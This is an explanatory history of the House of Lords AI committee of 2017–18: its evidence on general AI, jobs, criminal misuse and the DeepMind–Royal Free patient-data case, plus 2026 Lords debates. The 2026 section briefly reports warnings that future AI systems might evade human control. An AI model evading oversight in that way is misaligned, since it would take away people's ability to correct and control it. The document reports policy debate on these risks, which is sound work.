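# Evidence to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, 2017–18

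## How the committee gathered its evidence

In June 2017 the House of Lords, the upper house of the UK Parliament, appointed thirteen of its members to a Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence to study the economic, ethical and social effects of artificial intelligence (AI). The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones chaired the committee, which collected 223 written submissions, questioned 57 people in public and published its conclusions in *AI in the UK* on 16 April 2018. The transcripts and submissions record what researchers, companies, regulators and campaigners were telling Parliament about AI at the end of 2017, five years before ChatGPT. Only some of them had to answer questions in public, which affects how much weight to give their evidence.

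### What a Lords select committee can do

A House of Parliament appoints a select committee from among its own members to investigate a subject and report on it. The committee can make recommendations but cannot pass laws. Some Lords committees continue from one session of Parliament to the next, but the AI committee was "ad hoc", meaning that it was set up for a single task and ceased to exist once it had reported.

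The House of Lords' procedural handbook, the *Companion to the Standing Orders*, sets out the rules for calling witnesses. A committee's power to "send for persons, papers and records" is formally a power to compel, but in practice witnesses come voluntarily. A committee should issue a summons only as a last resort, when someone whose evidence is vital has refused repeated invitations. If that person still refuses, the committee reports the refusal to the House as an apparent contempt. It cannot compel an MP, or anyone outside the UK's jurisdiction, to attend. Government officials can also be hard to get. According to Hansard (2017), the official record, Lord Higgins complained in a Lords debate in April 2017 that a Treasury minister had kept officials away from an earlier ad hoc committee. He added that the government had then adopted many of that committee's ideas without acknowledging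 their source.

A committee's report is the text that a majority of its members agree on. Members who disagree may not publish a minority report, but they can move amendments, and the committee must print a record of proceedings if any disagreement goes to a vote. *AI in the UK* has ten appendices and no such record, so apparently there were no votes. Lord Clement-Jones told the House in November 2018 that the members had reached "such a high degree of unanimity", according to Hansard (2018). The government has undertaken to reply in writing to select committee reports, within two months if possible. But the AI committee ceased to exist once it had reported, so it could not press for a better reply. In July 2018 its former chairman told the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Review of Investigative and Scrutiny Committees* (2018), in an uncorrected transcript, that he would like ministers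 to appear again before a reconvened committee as soon as they had responded.

### Appointment, timetable and questions

Forty-five members of the Lords proposed subjects for committees in the 2017–18 session. The Liaison Committee, which advises the House on its committee work, recommended four, including artificial intelligence. It looked for subjects that would use members' expertise, complement the work of Commons committees, cut across government departments and fit into one session. The House appointed the AI committee on 29 June 2017 to study "the economic, ethical and social implications of advances in artificial intelligence" and recommend what to do about them. The motion, recorded in Hansard (2017), also let the committee appoint specialist advisers and travel within the United Kingdom, and required it to report by 31 March 2018. The order to print the report is dated 13 March,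 and the report was published a month later.

Other bodies had already studied the subject. In October 2016 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee concluded in a report on robotics and AI that it was too soon for specific AI regulations, and asked for a standing commission to work out principles. The Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences, published a report on machine learning in April 2017 that favoured regulation sector by sector over a single overarching scheme. Two government documents then appeared during the inquiry. The Hall-Pesenti Review, which the computer scientist Wendy Hall and the AI executive Jérôme Pesenti wrote for the government, was published on 15 October 2017 with 18 recommendations for growing the British AI industry. The Industrial Strategy White Paper followed on 27 November. In it the government responded to the review, made AI and data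 one of four "Grand Challenges" for the country and announced several new public bodies. Lord Clement-Jones later said that keeping up had left his committee "rather breathless". The committee questioned Hall in its first session and Pesenti near the end.

From the outset, the members asked themselves and their witnesses five questions. How does AI affect people's everyday lives, and how will that change? What opportunities does it offer the United Kingdom? What risks does it carry, and how can the country avoid them? What is a responsible way to engage the public about it? What ethical issues does it raise?

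The public invitation to submit written evidence was more specific. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *Call for evidence* (2017), dated 19 July, listed eleven questions and set a limit of six pages and a deadline of 6 September. The members said they wanted "pragmatic solutions". They asked when a lack of transparency in an AI system is acceptable, whether government should regulate AI, and who gains most and least from it. The wording was not entirely neutral, since one question asked how to address "the data-based monopolies of some large corporations", which assumes that such monopolies existed. None of the questions mentioned machines with human-level or greater intelligence. Respondents who wanted to discuss them had to do so under a general question about how AI would develop over the next 5, 10 and 20 years.

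### Who spoke in public and who did not

Written evidence is a submission sent in answer to such a call. The committee decides whether to accept each submission and publishes those it accepts under numbers such as AIC0234. The numbers are labels, not a count of submissions, and run to at least AIC0248. Senders included the governments of Canada, China, Japan and South Korea, Amnesty International, Thames Valley Police, the Children's Commissioner for England and the Online Dating Association.

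The committee took oral evidence, the answers that invited witnesses give in a recorded session, at 22 sessions between October and December 2017. Most sessions had two to four witnesses on a common subject. The committee numbered its questions from Q1 to Q223, and by coincidence it also received 223 written submissions. Academics spoke about computer science, law, robot ethics, education and history. Three journalists, two covering technology and one covering employment, had a session to themselves. The regulators included the Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, who enforced data protection law, and the Competition and Markets Authority. Privacy International and the Open Rights Group, which campaign on privacy and digital rights, appeared alongside the Open Data Institute. Two ministers, Matt Hancock and Lord Henley, answered for the government.

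Panels let members hear witnesses with opposing views together. In the session on military uses, Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who campaigned against autonomous weapons, sat with Alvin Wilby, head of research at the defence and electronics company Thales.

The contents list of the committee's *Collated Oral Evidence Volume* shows no session with Google or DeepMind, the Google-owned AI company in London, but both sent written evidence. The table lists them alongside Microsoft and the companies that gave oral evidence.

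| Company | Public session | Written evidence | Other contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Q76–84 | AIC0160 | techUK roundtable |
| Sage | Q76–84 | AIC0159 | none listed |
| SAP | Q76–84 | none | techUK roundtable |
| NVIDIA | Q38–45 | AIC0212 | none listed |
| Ocado | Q105–115 | AIC0050 | none listed |
| Fujitsu | Q105–115 | AIC0120 | none listed |
| Dyson | Q105–115 | none | none listed |
| Thales | Q153–162 | none | none listed |
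| Microsoft | none | AIC0149 | Cambridge visit; informal meeting with the chairman |
| DeepMind | none | AIC0234 | visit to its headquarters; techUK roundtable |
| Google | none | AIC0225 | techUK roundtable |

Amazon, Apple and Facebook do not appear anywhere in the list of witnesses. Their absence does not show that they refused to come, since a committee chooses whom to invite. But although the committee had asked pointedly in its call for evidence about the firms with the largest stores of consumer data, it never questioned them in public.

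Committee members could challenge witnesses in oral sessions, whereas people who sent written submissions chose which questions to answer and faced no follow-up. Public sessions were broadcast live on the web and followed by a verbatim transcript, which witnesses could correct for accuracy and supplement in writing. A minor example of such a challenge came on 28 November, when Viscount Ridley recalled "blood-curdling presentations" from 10 or 15 years earlier, according to which viruses would soon make computing impossible, and asked what could be learned from the fact that this had not happened. Mark Briers of the Alan Turing Institute, the national data science institute, gave some of the credit to government bodies. When Ridley asked whether it was the government or Apple, Briers conceded that it was a bit of both.

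The committee also gathered evidence on visits. Eight members went to DeepMind on 13 September 2017, before the first public session, and met two of its founders, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. They saw a system learn an arcade game and had a question-and-answer session. The visit was probably a better way to learn how the technology works than a hearing. The public record of it is a note of less than two pages in *AI in the UK*, arranged by topic. The note leaves out the members' questions and mostly doesn't say who made which point. The closest the committee came to questioning the company in public was a session with Julian Huppert, who chaired a review panel that DeepMind had set up for its health work.

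The note of the Cambridge visit on 16 November is fuller and names its speakers. Six members went to Microsoft's research laboratory, where its director, Christopher Bishop, told them that AI was overhyped but that software development really was being transformed. They also met two start-ups, Prowler.io and Healx, and academics at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Four days later, some members visited the BBC's Blue Room, a technology demonstration team. The last visit, on 7 December, was to a roundtable at techUK, the technology industry's trade association. The committee described this as an event for small and medium-sized enterprises, though Google, IBM, Oracle and Vodafone also sent people, and its note attributes no opinion to a named company. According to techUK's *House of Lords AI Committee Call for Evidence* (2017), the association had "already been working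 closely with the Committee" by July. Campaign groups took part in the public sessions, but none of the committee's four visits was to a campaign group.

### Members, interests and advisers

The members were not AI specialists. They included the sociologist Lord Giddens, the film producer Lord Puttnam, the science writer Viscount Ridley and the Bishop of Oxford. Ten of the thirteen declared interests that might bear on the inquiry, which the committee printed in an appendix. Lord Clement-Jones was a partner in the law firm DLA Piper and co-chaired a parliamentary group on AI. He also chaired the council of Queen Mary University of London, where two of the witnesses worked. Lord Levene chaired General Dynamics UK, a defence company. Lord Hollick was a director and shareholder of the industrial group Honeywell, and Baroness Rock sat on the board of the chip designer Imagination Technologies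 until November 2017, partway through the hearings. Lord Puttnam was on an advisory board of the consultancy Accenture in Ireland. Accenture's UK company sent written evidence, and both it and Lord Puttnam attended the techUK roundtable. No declaration mentions Google or DeepMind. Such connections are ordinary for working peers and do not show that anybody bent a conclusion, but they may matter to readers of the chapters on weapons or industry.

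Mateja Jamnik, a reader in AI at the University of Cambridge, gave the committee technical help and went on all four visits. The members also took a lesson from the company ASI Data Science in how to program a neural network. This is a program made of layers of simple processing units. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, weights them and passes a signal on if the result clears a threshold. Training adjusts the weights and thresholds until similar inputs give consistent outputs. The lesson may have helped the members understand why the people who build such a system can struggle to explain how it reached a particular answer.

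A second adviser, Angélica Agredo Montealegre, a doctoral student at King's College London, wrote a history of British government policy on AI. Much of it concerns the Alvey Programme, a £350 million computing research effort of the 1980s that failed to make British information technology firms more competitive. She concluded that the government had set up projects without a clear idea of how they would reach their commercial and public goals. The committee acknowledged that her work had informed its recommendations.

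### How to trace a conclusion, and what "AI" meant

The committee numbered every paragraph of its report and, at the end, listed its conclusions and recommendations with the number of the paragraph where each first appears. To trace the evidence behind one, a reader can turn to that paragraph, read the discussion leading up to it and follow the footnotes. In the footnotes, "Q 10 (Sarah O'Connor)" refers to the *Financial Times* journalist's answer to question 10 in the oral evidence, and an AIC number refers to a written submission. Paragraph 42, for instance, includes the observation that even young people were often surprised by how far AI had spread in automated decisions. Its footnote cites Koene (2017), *Written evidence (AIC0208)*, from a University of Nottingham researcher who worked on a project called UnBias. He dated it 9 September, three days after the deadline, but the committee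 accepted it. Such a footnote shows that the committee used the evidence, but not that the evidence settled the matter. Where there is no footnote or shared wording, one can safely say only that a witness and the committee agreed.

Respondents sent in dozens of definitions of AI. The committee adopted the one in the Industrial Strategy White Paper, which described AI as technologies that can perform tasks that would otherwise need human intelligence, such as visual perception, speech recognition and translation. It added that AI systems of the day could usually learn or adapt. Throughout its report, the committee distinguished between *narrow AI* and *artificial general intelligence*, or general AI. Narrow AI performs specific tasks within a limited range, perhaps better than a person. General AI would be a machine that could think, or at least convincingly simulate thinking, across the full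 range of human intellectual abilities, and possibly surpass them.

Unless it said otherwise, the committee used "AI" to mean narrow AI. It reasoned that recent progress had been in narrow systems, which would probably affect people most, whereas there had been "little to no progress" towards general AI. This judgement, on page 15 of the report, is important because it determines which risks the committee treats as real in the remaining chapters. Its footnote cites only AIC0174, the written evidence of Michael Wooldridge, head of computer science at Oxford. Wooldridge had also been on the committee's first panel, along with Nick Bostrom, the philosopher best known for arguing that general AI could endanger humanity.

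## What witnesses said about general AI, jobs and misuse

The first public session, on 10 October 2017, was the members' best chance to test Wooldridge's claim about general AI against a witness who took the prospect seriously, but they asked only two questions about it. The third witness was Wendy Hall.

### General AI in the first session

Lord Clement-Jones began by asking for the biggest opportunities and risks "over the coming decade", and Bostrom mostly kept to that period. He talked about search engines, advertising, self-driving cars, surveillance and autonomous weapons. He said AI systems at the time were good at recognising patterns but had very little ability to reason, use common sense or understand language, and he thought it an open question how much that would change in ten years. No member asked him about the dangers of general AI, the subject he was best known for, though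 members knew who he was. Viscount Ridley had declared as an interest a trip to Mexico the year before to debate with him. Bostrom came closest to the subject when he said it might not be too early to plan for a "transition to the machine intelligence era" that would benefit all of humanity.

Ridley asked Wooldridge about the statement in his written evidence that there had been essentially no progress towards general AI. Wooldridge described general AI as the field's big dream of conscious, self-aware machines that could hold a conversation like the one in the room. He said the real advances of the past decade had all come on narrow tasks such as recognising faces, where a program can learn from masses of examples of right and wrong answers. He said conscious machines were not in sight "at the moment", but not impossible. He admitted that the claim was possibly provocative, and the kind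 of thing to discuss over a pint of beer.

Lord Giddens asked whether the obstacle was a lack of progress or a matter of logic. He cited the Chinese room argument, in which the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook that gives a suitable written reply to any question in Chinese. People outside would think the person understood the language, but he or she would only be matching shapes. Searle argued that a computer program likewise has syntax (rules for handling symbols) but no semantics (a grasp of what the symbols are about). Giddens added that mastering meaning requires being an agent in the real world with a saturated knowledge of human society, and he did not see how AI could ever achieve that.

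Bostrom replied that this fitted older AI better than newer AI. In older systems, the letter A could stand for "apple" and the program could draw logical conclusions about A, but it could not recognise an apple. A modern system learns its representation of an apple from many pictures. A software agent can also learn by handling virtual apples, and a robot could handle real ones, linking the symbol to seeing and moving.

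This answered Giddens's point about agency better than it answered Searle, who in 1980 had considered a robot with a camera and limbs and thought it would still only be following rules. Neither Giddens nor Bostrom foresaw how AI would develop. The language models behind ChatGPT learned mostly from text, with little of the contact with objects that Bostrom was relying on, yet they can hold the sort of conversation that Wooldridge had treated as a mark of general AI. Philosophers still dispute whether such systems understand anything. Giddens had said this question mattered for how far AI would intrude into job markets, but it probably matters less there than he thought, since an employer can replace a clerk with a machine that does the work without understanding it.

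### How general AI dropped out of the report

In paragraph 16, the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence restated Wooldridge's claim as its own, saying there had been "little to no progress" on general AI. The committee's definition of general AI included a machine that convincingly simulated human thinking. When Ridley asked Wooldridge about the same written evidence, however, he spoke about conscious machines. A machine could meet the committee's definition without being conscious, so his view that conscious machines were not in sight does not settle how close anyone was to general AI as the committee defined it. The committee also left out his qualification "at the moment".

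Other witnesses thought that superintelligence, meaning a machine whose cognitive abilities far surpass those of humans, was taking attention away from more immediate problems. The committee reported this view in paragraph 43, citing written evidence from John Naughton, an academic who writes about technology, and Toby Walsh, an AI researcher. That paragraph is in a chapter about public understanding, where the committee did not adopt the view. The committee also recorded that many people connected with AI development wanted better publicity for their field and feared a backlash like the one against genetically modified crops. Developers had an interest in calling the fears exaggerated, although that does not make them wrong. The committee adopted the view in its summary, saying that the real opportunities and risks of AI were "far more mundane, yet still pressing".

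There were good reasons for this in 2018. Each system the members saw on their visits did one kind of task. Microsoft's InnerEye, for instance, marked up a cancer patient's scan in 20 seconds, which takes a specialist between 90 minutes and two days. Even Bostrom agreed that AI largely lacked reasoning and common sense. The field also had a record of overpromising. In the 1960s some experts expected to solve machine intelligence "within a generation", but two long slumps in confidence followed, which researchers call AI winters. Meanwhile, biased decisions and the careless use of personal data were already doing harm, and the committee had nine months to report. Sarah Dillon, of the Leverhulme Centre in Cambridge, told visiting members that the real issues were systems that were incompetent, or whose values did not match society's closely enough, rather than malevolent machines.

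The inference from slow progress to low risk is weak. Other researchers at the Leverhulme Centre told the same visitors that nobody had good ways of measuring intelligence, or benchmarks for judging the progress of projects like AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. If so, the claim of "little to no progress" was firmer than anyone could justify. The note of the DeepMind visit also includes the remark that no one could fully comprehend the capabilities of possible future systems. A danger that is unlikely within ten years can still deserve attention if the harm would be large enough, and paragraph 16 contains no argument on that point.

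Lord Rees, the Astronomer Royal and a co-founder of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argued that AI's future was uncertain when the Lords debated the report on 19 November 2018 (*Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report)*). He called the report timely and balanced. He said AI was still "at the baby stage" and that it would be rash to predict the next twenty years, since few people twenty years earlier had foreseen what smartphones would do. He noted that AlphaGo Zero, a later version of the Go program, had reached its goal several years sooner than its makers expected. He also cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks's view that such projections would remain science fiction for a long time, but did not take a side. Rees also saw a barrier that he thought machines might never get past. Game-playing programs learn from millions of fast games, whereas learning about people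 means watching real homes and workplaces in real time. AI systems later got around much of this barrier by learning from the written record of human life.

### The risk centres and the misuse of AI

Three university centres that study the long-term effects of AI sent written evidence: Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and the two Cambridge centres. In *Written Evidence to Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (Beard, 2017), Simon Beard and colleagues from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and elsewhere first discussed the benefits of AI, urging the committee to weigh their distribution as well as their size. They then raised the potential for catastrophic risk under the question on ethics, because the call for evidence had no question about catastrophe. Last, on governance, they warned that government intervention could make the risks worse as well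 as better. According to Beard, the Leverhulme Centre's separate submission was mainly the work of its executive director, Stephen Cave.

These centres influenced the report most clearly through what they wrote and said about the misuse of AI. At the first session, Ridley quoted the Oxford institute's proposal for a government commitment to AI for the common good, but in the chapter on risks the committee cited the institute on a more immediate concern, "spear phishing". This means sending an email tailored to one person or organisation, usually to steal data or install harmful software. The time needed to write such emails limits the number of victims, and the institute pointed out that AI could remove this limit. The same danger appears at the front of the report, in an imagined day in the near future. The reader gets a message, apparently from a partner, asking for bank login details,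 decides that it is probably a fake, and wonders how the spammers captured the partner's writing style. The footnote cites *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which 26 experts from the Oxford and Cambridge risk centres, OpenAI and other organisations published in February 2018, weeks before the committee finished.

During the committee's visit to Cambridge, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shahar Avin and Martina Kunz gave a presentation on "bad actors", in which they said AI could "super-charge" targeted cyberattacks by letting hackers personalise them on a much larger scale. The committee used the same unusual verb to open its discussion of criminal misuse. The presenters also warned of an arms race between nations and were not optimistic about international restrictions. Leverhulme researchers thought AI researchers were often naive about how others might apply their work, and suggested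 that about 1% of research on applications with a high risk of misuse should stay unpublished.

Twelve days later the committee asked Mark Briers of the Alan Turing Institute and Chris Hankin, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, about the problem. Briers agreed that researchers had a duty to guard against obvious misuse, but he preferred principles to fixed rules. He said that the designers of 3D printers had perhaps not foreseen printed guns, and that a ban would have deprived medicine of a great deal. Hankin mentioned "bug bounties", the rewards that software companies pay to people who report flaws. His institute let contacts at the government's National Cyber Security Centre check papers before publication.

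The committee's recommendation was stricter than Briers's principles and applied at an earlier stage than the Leverhulme proposal. It said that universities and research councils should not fund AI researchers until the applicants had shown how others might misuse the work and what they would do to prevent it. The report moves directly from the Leverhulme claim to the two witnesses' answers and then to this recommendation, so the evidence did shape it. But the recommendation could only affect research that depended on grants, so it would not cover companies that funded their own work. The committee had itself observed that leadership in AI research had passed from governments and universities to private companies.

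Briers said that in several years in industry he had seen no sign of AI in the malicious software that got into corporate networks. He expected that to change within five to ten years, starting with hackers who worked for states and spreading to others within about ten. Hankin said that ready-made code libraries already let people use machine learning without understanding it deeply. For the moment he saw AI mainly as a defence, since it could learn what normal network traffic looked like and flag anything odd, though with too many false alarms. They agreed that the famous attacks of 2017, such as WannaCry, had nothing to do with AI. Hankin blamed them on users' failure to update their software.

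Briers's timing was good. In September 2025, nearly eight years after the session, the AI company Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that used agentic AI, meaning AI that carries out a series of actions by itself. *AI Systems* (Clement-Jones, 2026) described it as the first documented large-scale campaign of this kind. Anthropic attributed it to a group backed by the Chinese state, which fits Briers's expectation that states would come first. He was less accurate about the weapon, because he had pictured states developing intelligent cyberweapons that others would later get hold of, whereas these attackers misused a commercial model that anyone could pay for.

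### Jobs and driverless cars

Most of the job forecasts the committee heard built on one study. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne judged which occupations computers could take over with existing or near-future technology, and concluded that about 47% of American employment was at risk. Economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, then pointed out that a job consists of many tasks and that machines can seldom do all of them. The accountancy firm PwC applied this method to Britain and estimated that up to 30% of jobs were at high risk by the 2030s, though it expected economic growth to create about as many new ones. Future Advocacy, a think tank, estimated the risk in each parliamentary constituency. Its chief executive, Olly Buston, told the committee that between 20% and 40% of jobs in each were at high risk by the early 2030s. Hayes and Harlington had the highest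 share, because Heathrow airport supports many driving and warehouse jobs there.

All of these are estimates of what machines could do, not of what employers will have them do. Richard Susskind, a writer on law and technology, thought it a fallacy that a machine can only match professionals by copying them. "People do not want surgeons, they want health", he said, and a treatment that avoided surgery could displace surgeons without doing any of their tasks. Counting the tasks in today's jobs would miss this. Although he made some predictions about job losses himself, he called many such predictions "entirely unreliable".

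Ridley asked why this time should be different. He said people had warned about automation since the threshing machine, yet employment had risen. Susskind answered that new jobs would appear again, but machines would increasingly take those too. He expected the 2020s to be a decade of "redeployment rather than unemployment", with far less work for people from the 2030s or 2040s. Hall was more hopeful about the total number of jobs but said this was no comfort to truck drivers. She wanted the country to place more value on work that needs empathy, such as care for the old. When Baroness Bakewell asked how she would feel about a lorry driver caring for her mother, she replied, "why not?" Bostrom doubted that AI would be the main cause of job losses over ten years, given offshoring and online retail, and recommended a general labour market policy over one aimed at AI. Henrietta Moore of University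 College London considered the quality of work a more pressing problem than the number of jobs. She said at least 10 million people in the United Kingdom were already in very insecure work.

The boldest forecast came in written evidence from the company Contact Centre Systems. It expected the number of people dealing with customers to fall by around 40% by 2020 and 70% by 2025, in an industry that employed just under a million. The table compares this and the other main forecasts with the position in late 2026.

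| Witness | Forecast in 2017 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wooldridge | Driverless vehicles on British motorways "entirely plausible" within five years | Missed: none in ordinary use by October 2022 |
| Wooldridge | Driverless cars the norm within 20 years | Not due until 2037 |
| Contact Centre Systems | 70% fewer people in customer service by 2025 | Missed by a wide margin |
| Bostrom | AI not clearly the main cause of job displacement over ten years | Due in October 2027 |
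| Future Advocacy | 20–40% of jobs in each constituency at high risk by the early 2030s | Not yet due, and a measure of exposure, not of losses |
| Susskind | Redeployment in the 2020s, far less work for people afterwards | First part has three years to run |

Wooldridge was the panel's most doubtful witness about general AI, and he looks too cautious now. He was also the most confident about driverless cars, and there he looks too optimistic. He said that the technology was "solved" and that the remaining work was to roll it out and deal with the social and legal issues. Bostrom said only that ten years might be enough to start seeing an effect. His view has held up better, as driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities.

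The committee cited Susskind, Moore and Buston on the weakness of the predictions, and concluded that forecasts of jobs lost and created were "inevitably speculative". It still expected AI to put both blue- and white-collar jobs at risk, so it recommended retraining, which would be useful under almost any of the forecasts. The government had already announced a National Retraining Scheme, with an initial £64 million and a first focus on digital skills and construction. The committee supported the scheme, asked industry to match the public money and wanted the people retrained to be representative of the population. Susskind had warned in writing that retraining would be hard, because few redundant truck drivers have the education to become software engineers. In January 2026 the government was promising to train 7.5 million workers in essential AI skills by 2030, but teaching people to use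 AI in their current jobs is a different task from finding new work for people it displaces.

### General AI in the Lords in January 2026

On 8 January 2026 the Lords held a short debate on whether advanced AI would stay safe and controllable. Lord Fairfax of Cameron had asked for it after the head of MI5, the domestic security service, warned of future AI systems that might evade human control. According to Hansard (2026), Fairfax said that superintelligence could arrive as early as 2030. He urged the government to recognise it as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and seek an international ban. Baroness Cass agreed with almost all of this, but feared that his five-year timetable for action was too long. Lord Goldsmith wanted superintelligence prohibited until somebody knew how to control it. Much of their evidence came from statements by AI company executives and well-known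 scientists, and Fairfax had prepared his speech with help from ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban, so the debate is better evidence of how far opinion in the House had moved than of when superintelligence will arrive.

Not everyone had changed their view. Baroness Bennett spoke of hype, and said a growing number of experts thought language models would never reach human-level intelligence without some physical embodiment. Giddens had said something similar in 2017. Baroness Kidron feared that, long before any machine became too clever, Britain would lose control by depending on foreign companies whose systems it could not inspect or abandon. In *AI Systems*, the Conservative peer Camrose (2026) recalled that general AI had been more of a thought experiment when he first studied the subject in 1999, and said the technology was moving faster than anyone had expected.

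In 2018 the committee set general AI aside in a sentence. Lord Leong, replying for the government, later said that some experts believed it could arrive by 2030, then four years away, but that there was considerable debate about the timing. The government was preparing for the possibility of rapid progress. Its AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, and up to £15 million would go to research on keeping such systems controllable. He did not commit to a date or a ban.

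The committee's former chairman had changed his emphasis more than the government had. In a debate on 29 January about an international moratorium, Clement-Jones (2026), in *Superintelligent AI*, said that many experts expected superintelligence within five to ten years and that no method existed to control it. He supported prohibiting its development until scientists broadly agreed on how to do it safely and the public was strongly in favour. He mentioned his old committee only to regret that nobody had followed its advice on how to regulate AI.

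## DeepMind, patient data and decisions that cannot be explained

The committee put several immediate problems ahead of general AI, and one of them was the careless use of personal data. Its members asked about a recent British case. From 2015 the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, which runs hospitals for the publicly funded National Health Service (NHS), gave DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients. DeepMind never answered questions about this in a public session, so members asked other witnesses instead.

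### The Royal Free agreement

The trust signed its agreement on 30 September 2015 with Google UK Limited, an affiliate of DeepMind. According to Inside Privacy's *UK hospital DeepMind trial failed to comply with UK data protection law*, the records were partial but identified people who had come for treatment in the previous five years. The barristers' chambers 11KBW (2024) describe a bulk transfer in October 2015, followed by a live feed until 29 September 2017. The feed was therefore still running when committee members visited DeepMind that month.

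DeepMind wanted the data for Streams, a mobile app that alerts doctors to acute kidney injury. The committee pointed out that Streams did not use AI, but witnesses repeatedly cited it as a warning about AI in the NHS. In July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, ruled that the trust had broken the Data Protection Act 1998. One failing listed in the ICO's *Royal Free* (2017) was that the trust had not adequately told patients about the use of their data in the test. The ruling was against the trust, not DeepMind, and the ICO asked the trust to sign an undertaking to change its practices.

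Lord Hollick asked Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner, whether the trust had consulted her office beforehand. It had not, and the law did not require it to. Denham told the committee that, if consulted, she would have questioned the decision not to anonymise the records, looked at the contract and asked for a privacy impact assessment, "which did not exist". The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union law due to apply from May 2018, would make such an assessment compulsory for arrangements of this kind.

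At the same session Mercedes Bunz, who studied digital media at the University of Westminster, said that DeepMind had received the data of 1.6 million patients from Moorfields Eye Hospital, and added, "We want more of that". She had confused two agreements. The Moorfields agreement covered a million eye scans, and DeepMind (2016) announced it as the company's first medical research project with an NHS trust.

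| | Royal Free | Moorfields |
|---|---|---|
| Data | About 1.6 million partial patient records | One million past eye scans and some related information |
| Identifiable? | Yes | No, according to DeepMind |
| Purpose | Developing and testing an app for patient care | Research on two diseases that cause blindness |
| Machine learning? | No | Yes |

Because Bunz cited the wrong number, she seemed to be recommending the transfer that Denham, who sat on the same panel, had found unlawful. Nobody corrected her, but the committee linked the figure to the right hospital in its report.

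Members also wanted to know what the NHS should get in return for patient data. At the first session Hollick asked about "the right terms of trade", and worried that if the data were open to everyone the benefits might go "straight to Silicon Valley". Michael Wooldridge thought existing data protection law was sound, if people applied it. Baroness Grender asked whether the country would look back in 100 years and see that it had sold a natural asset cheaply, piece by piece.

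Nick Bostrom gave her the most useful answer on price. He said NHS data might soon lose its value for training a program to read chest X-rays, because other countries were releasing their own data. China had just put one to two million health records online. But a company that wanted to keep advising British patients would need continuing access to their records, which would give the NHS some bargaining power. He thought the NHS might do better to use that power to improve care and get research published than to chase "every last penny".

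The committee concluded that there must be "no repeat" of the controversy, saying that another one would stop the NHS from adopting AI and could stifle innovation. That concern is separate from whether the trust had wronged its patients. The committee asked for a national framework for sharing NHS data by the end of 2018, which would let patients opt out. In September 2018 the health department published a voluntary code of conduct for data-driven technology.

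Andrew Prismall, a Royal Free patient, sued Google and DeepMind in 2022 on behalf of all 1.6 million people. He claimed misuse of private information, a civil wrong distinct from a breach of data protection law. The High Court threw the case out in 2023 because he had no prospect of showing that the companies had misused private information about every one of them, or that all of them could expect privacy, according to Claims Journal's *Google Defeats UK Privacy Lawsuit Over Medical Data Deal* (2024). The Court of Appeal upheld that decision in *Prismall v Google UK Ltd* (2024).

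Prismall was suing on behalf of a whole class of patients and so had to rely on what they all had in common. That was difficult because one patient's record might contain almost nothing, and another patient might already have made the same facts public. The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Court of Appeal considers the test for CPR 19.8 representative actions* quotes the judges as saying that such claims are "always going to be very difficult to bring". The courts therefore never decided whether the transfer had wronged any particular patient, and the ICO's ruling still stands.

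### What DeepMind told the committee

The committee visited DeepMind ten weeks after the ICO's ruling. The official note of the visit mentions Streams as an app in use at the Royal Free, but not the ruling. Its closest reference is a remark that DeepMind had set up its health review panel partly because of "the ethical issues raised in accessing patient data". The note omits members' questions, so they may well have asked about the case.

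DeepMind's staff told the visiting members that most NHS data was still on paper, and that cleaning and labelling the Moorfields scans had taken a year. The staff worried that premature regulation would hinder research. Both groups discussed whether a "kite mark", a label for products that meet an agreed standard, could be a first step towards industry-led rules. DeepMind also described its aim of building the first general-purpose learning machine, one that could adapt to any task. This was close to general AI, a subject the members would later set aside.

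In its written evidence, AIC0234, DeepMind agreed that the NHS should be "recompensed" when it provides data for AI development, but said there were many ways to return value. It also said that the NHS could not set aside resources to explore what AI could do, leaving clinicians ill-equipped to use it. Julian Huppert, the chair of DeepMind's review panel, gave an example of payment in kind, in which the Royal Free would have Streams free for five years in exchange for testing it. The exchange may have been fair, but nobody had valued what the trust handed over, and the offer did not set what the trust would pay after the five years.

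Javier Ruiz Diaz of the Open Rights Group objected that DeepMind's contracts with NHS trusts gave it exclusive ownership of all the intellectual property it developed, including software, data, algorithms and know-how. When it announced the Moorfields project, DeepMind had stressed that "we never own the data – the NHS does". Both statements can be true, but much of the commercial value lies in what a company builds from the data, so owning the original records may bring a hospital rather little.

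In August 2018 Moorfields and DeepMind published results from a system that was about as good as leading specialists at recommending how urgently patients needed treatment. DeepMind's health team was then to join Google Health, and Moorfields Eye Hospital's *DeepMind Updates* (2019) announced that the hospital had transferred its agreements after "months of careful consideration". Moorfields expected to gain from Google's resources, but its partner was now a division of Google rather than the London research company it had chosen.

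### Who owns data, and who profits from it

Lord Clement-Jones opened both panels on 31 October 2017 by asking who should own data, and most witnesses disliked the question. Denham preferred to talk about "custody and control". She said that if a patient tells a doctor something, the doctor arguably owns the record, but the patient should still have rights over its use. Sandra Wachter, a lawyer at the Oxford Internet Institute, said that data protection law exists to protect people, not data.

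Olivier Thereaux of the Open Data Institute, which promotes wider access to data, said the record of a phone call concerns the caller, the person who answers and the phone companies, so it can't easily belong to any one of them. Two people can also hold the same data without depriving each other of it. Ruiz Diaz cited a 2014 case in which the Court of Appeal declined to treat a database as property that someone could possess. Bunz was the exception, saying the state should take responsibility for owning large public datasets and prepare them for use in research and business, because an individual's data is worth little by itself.

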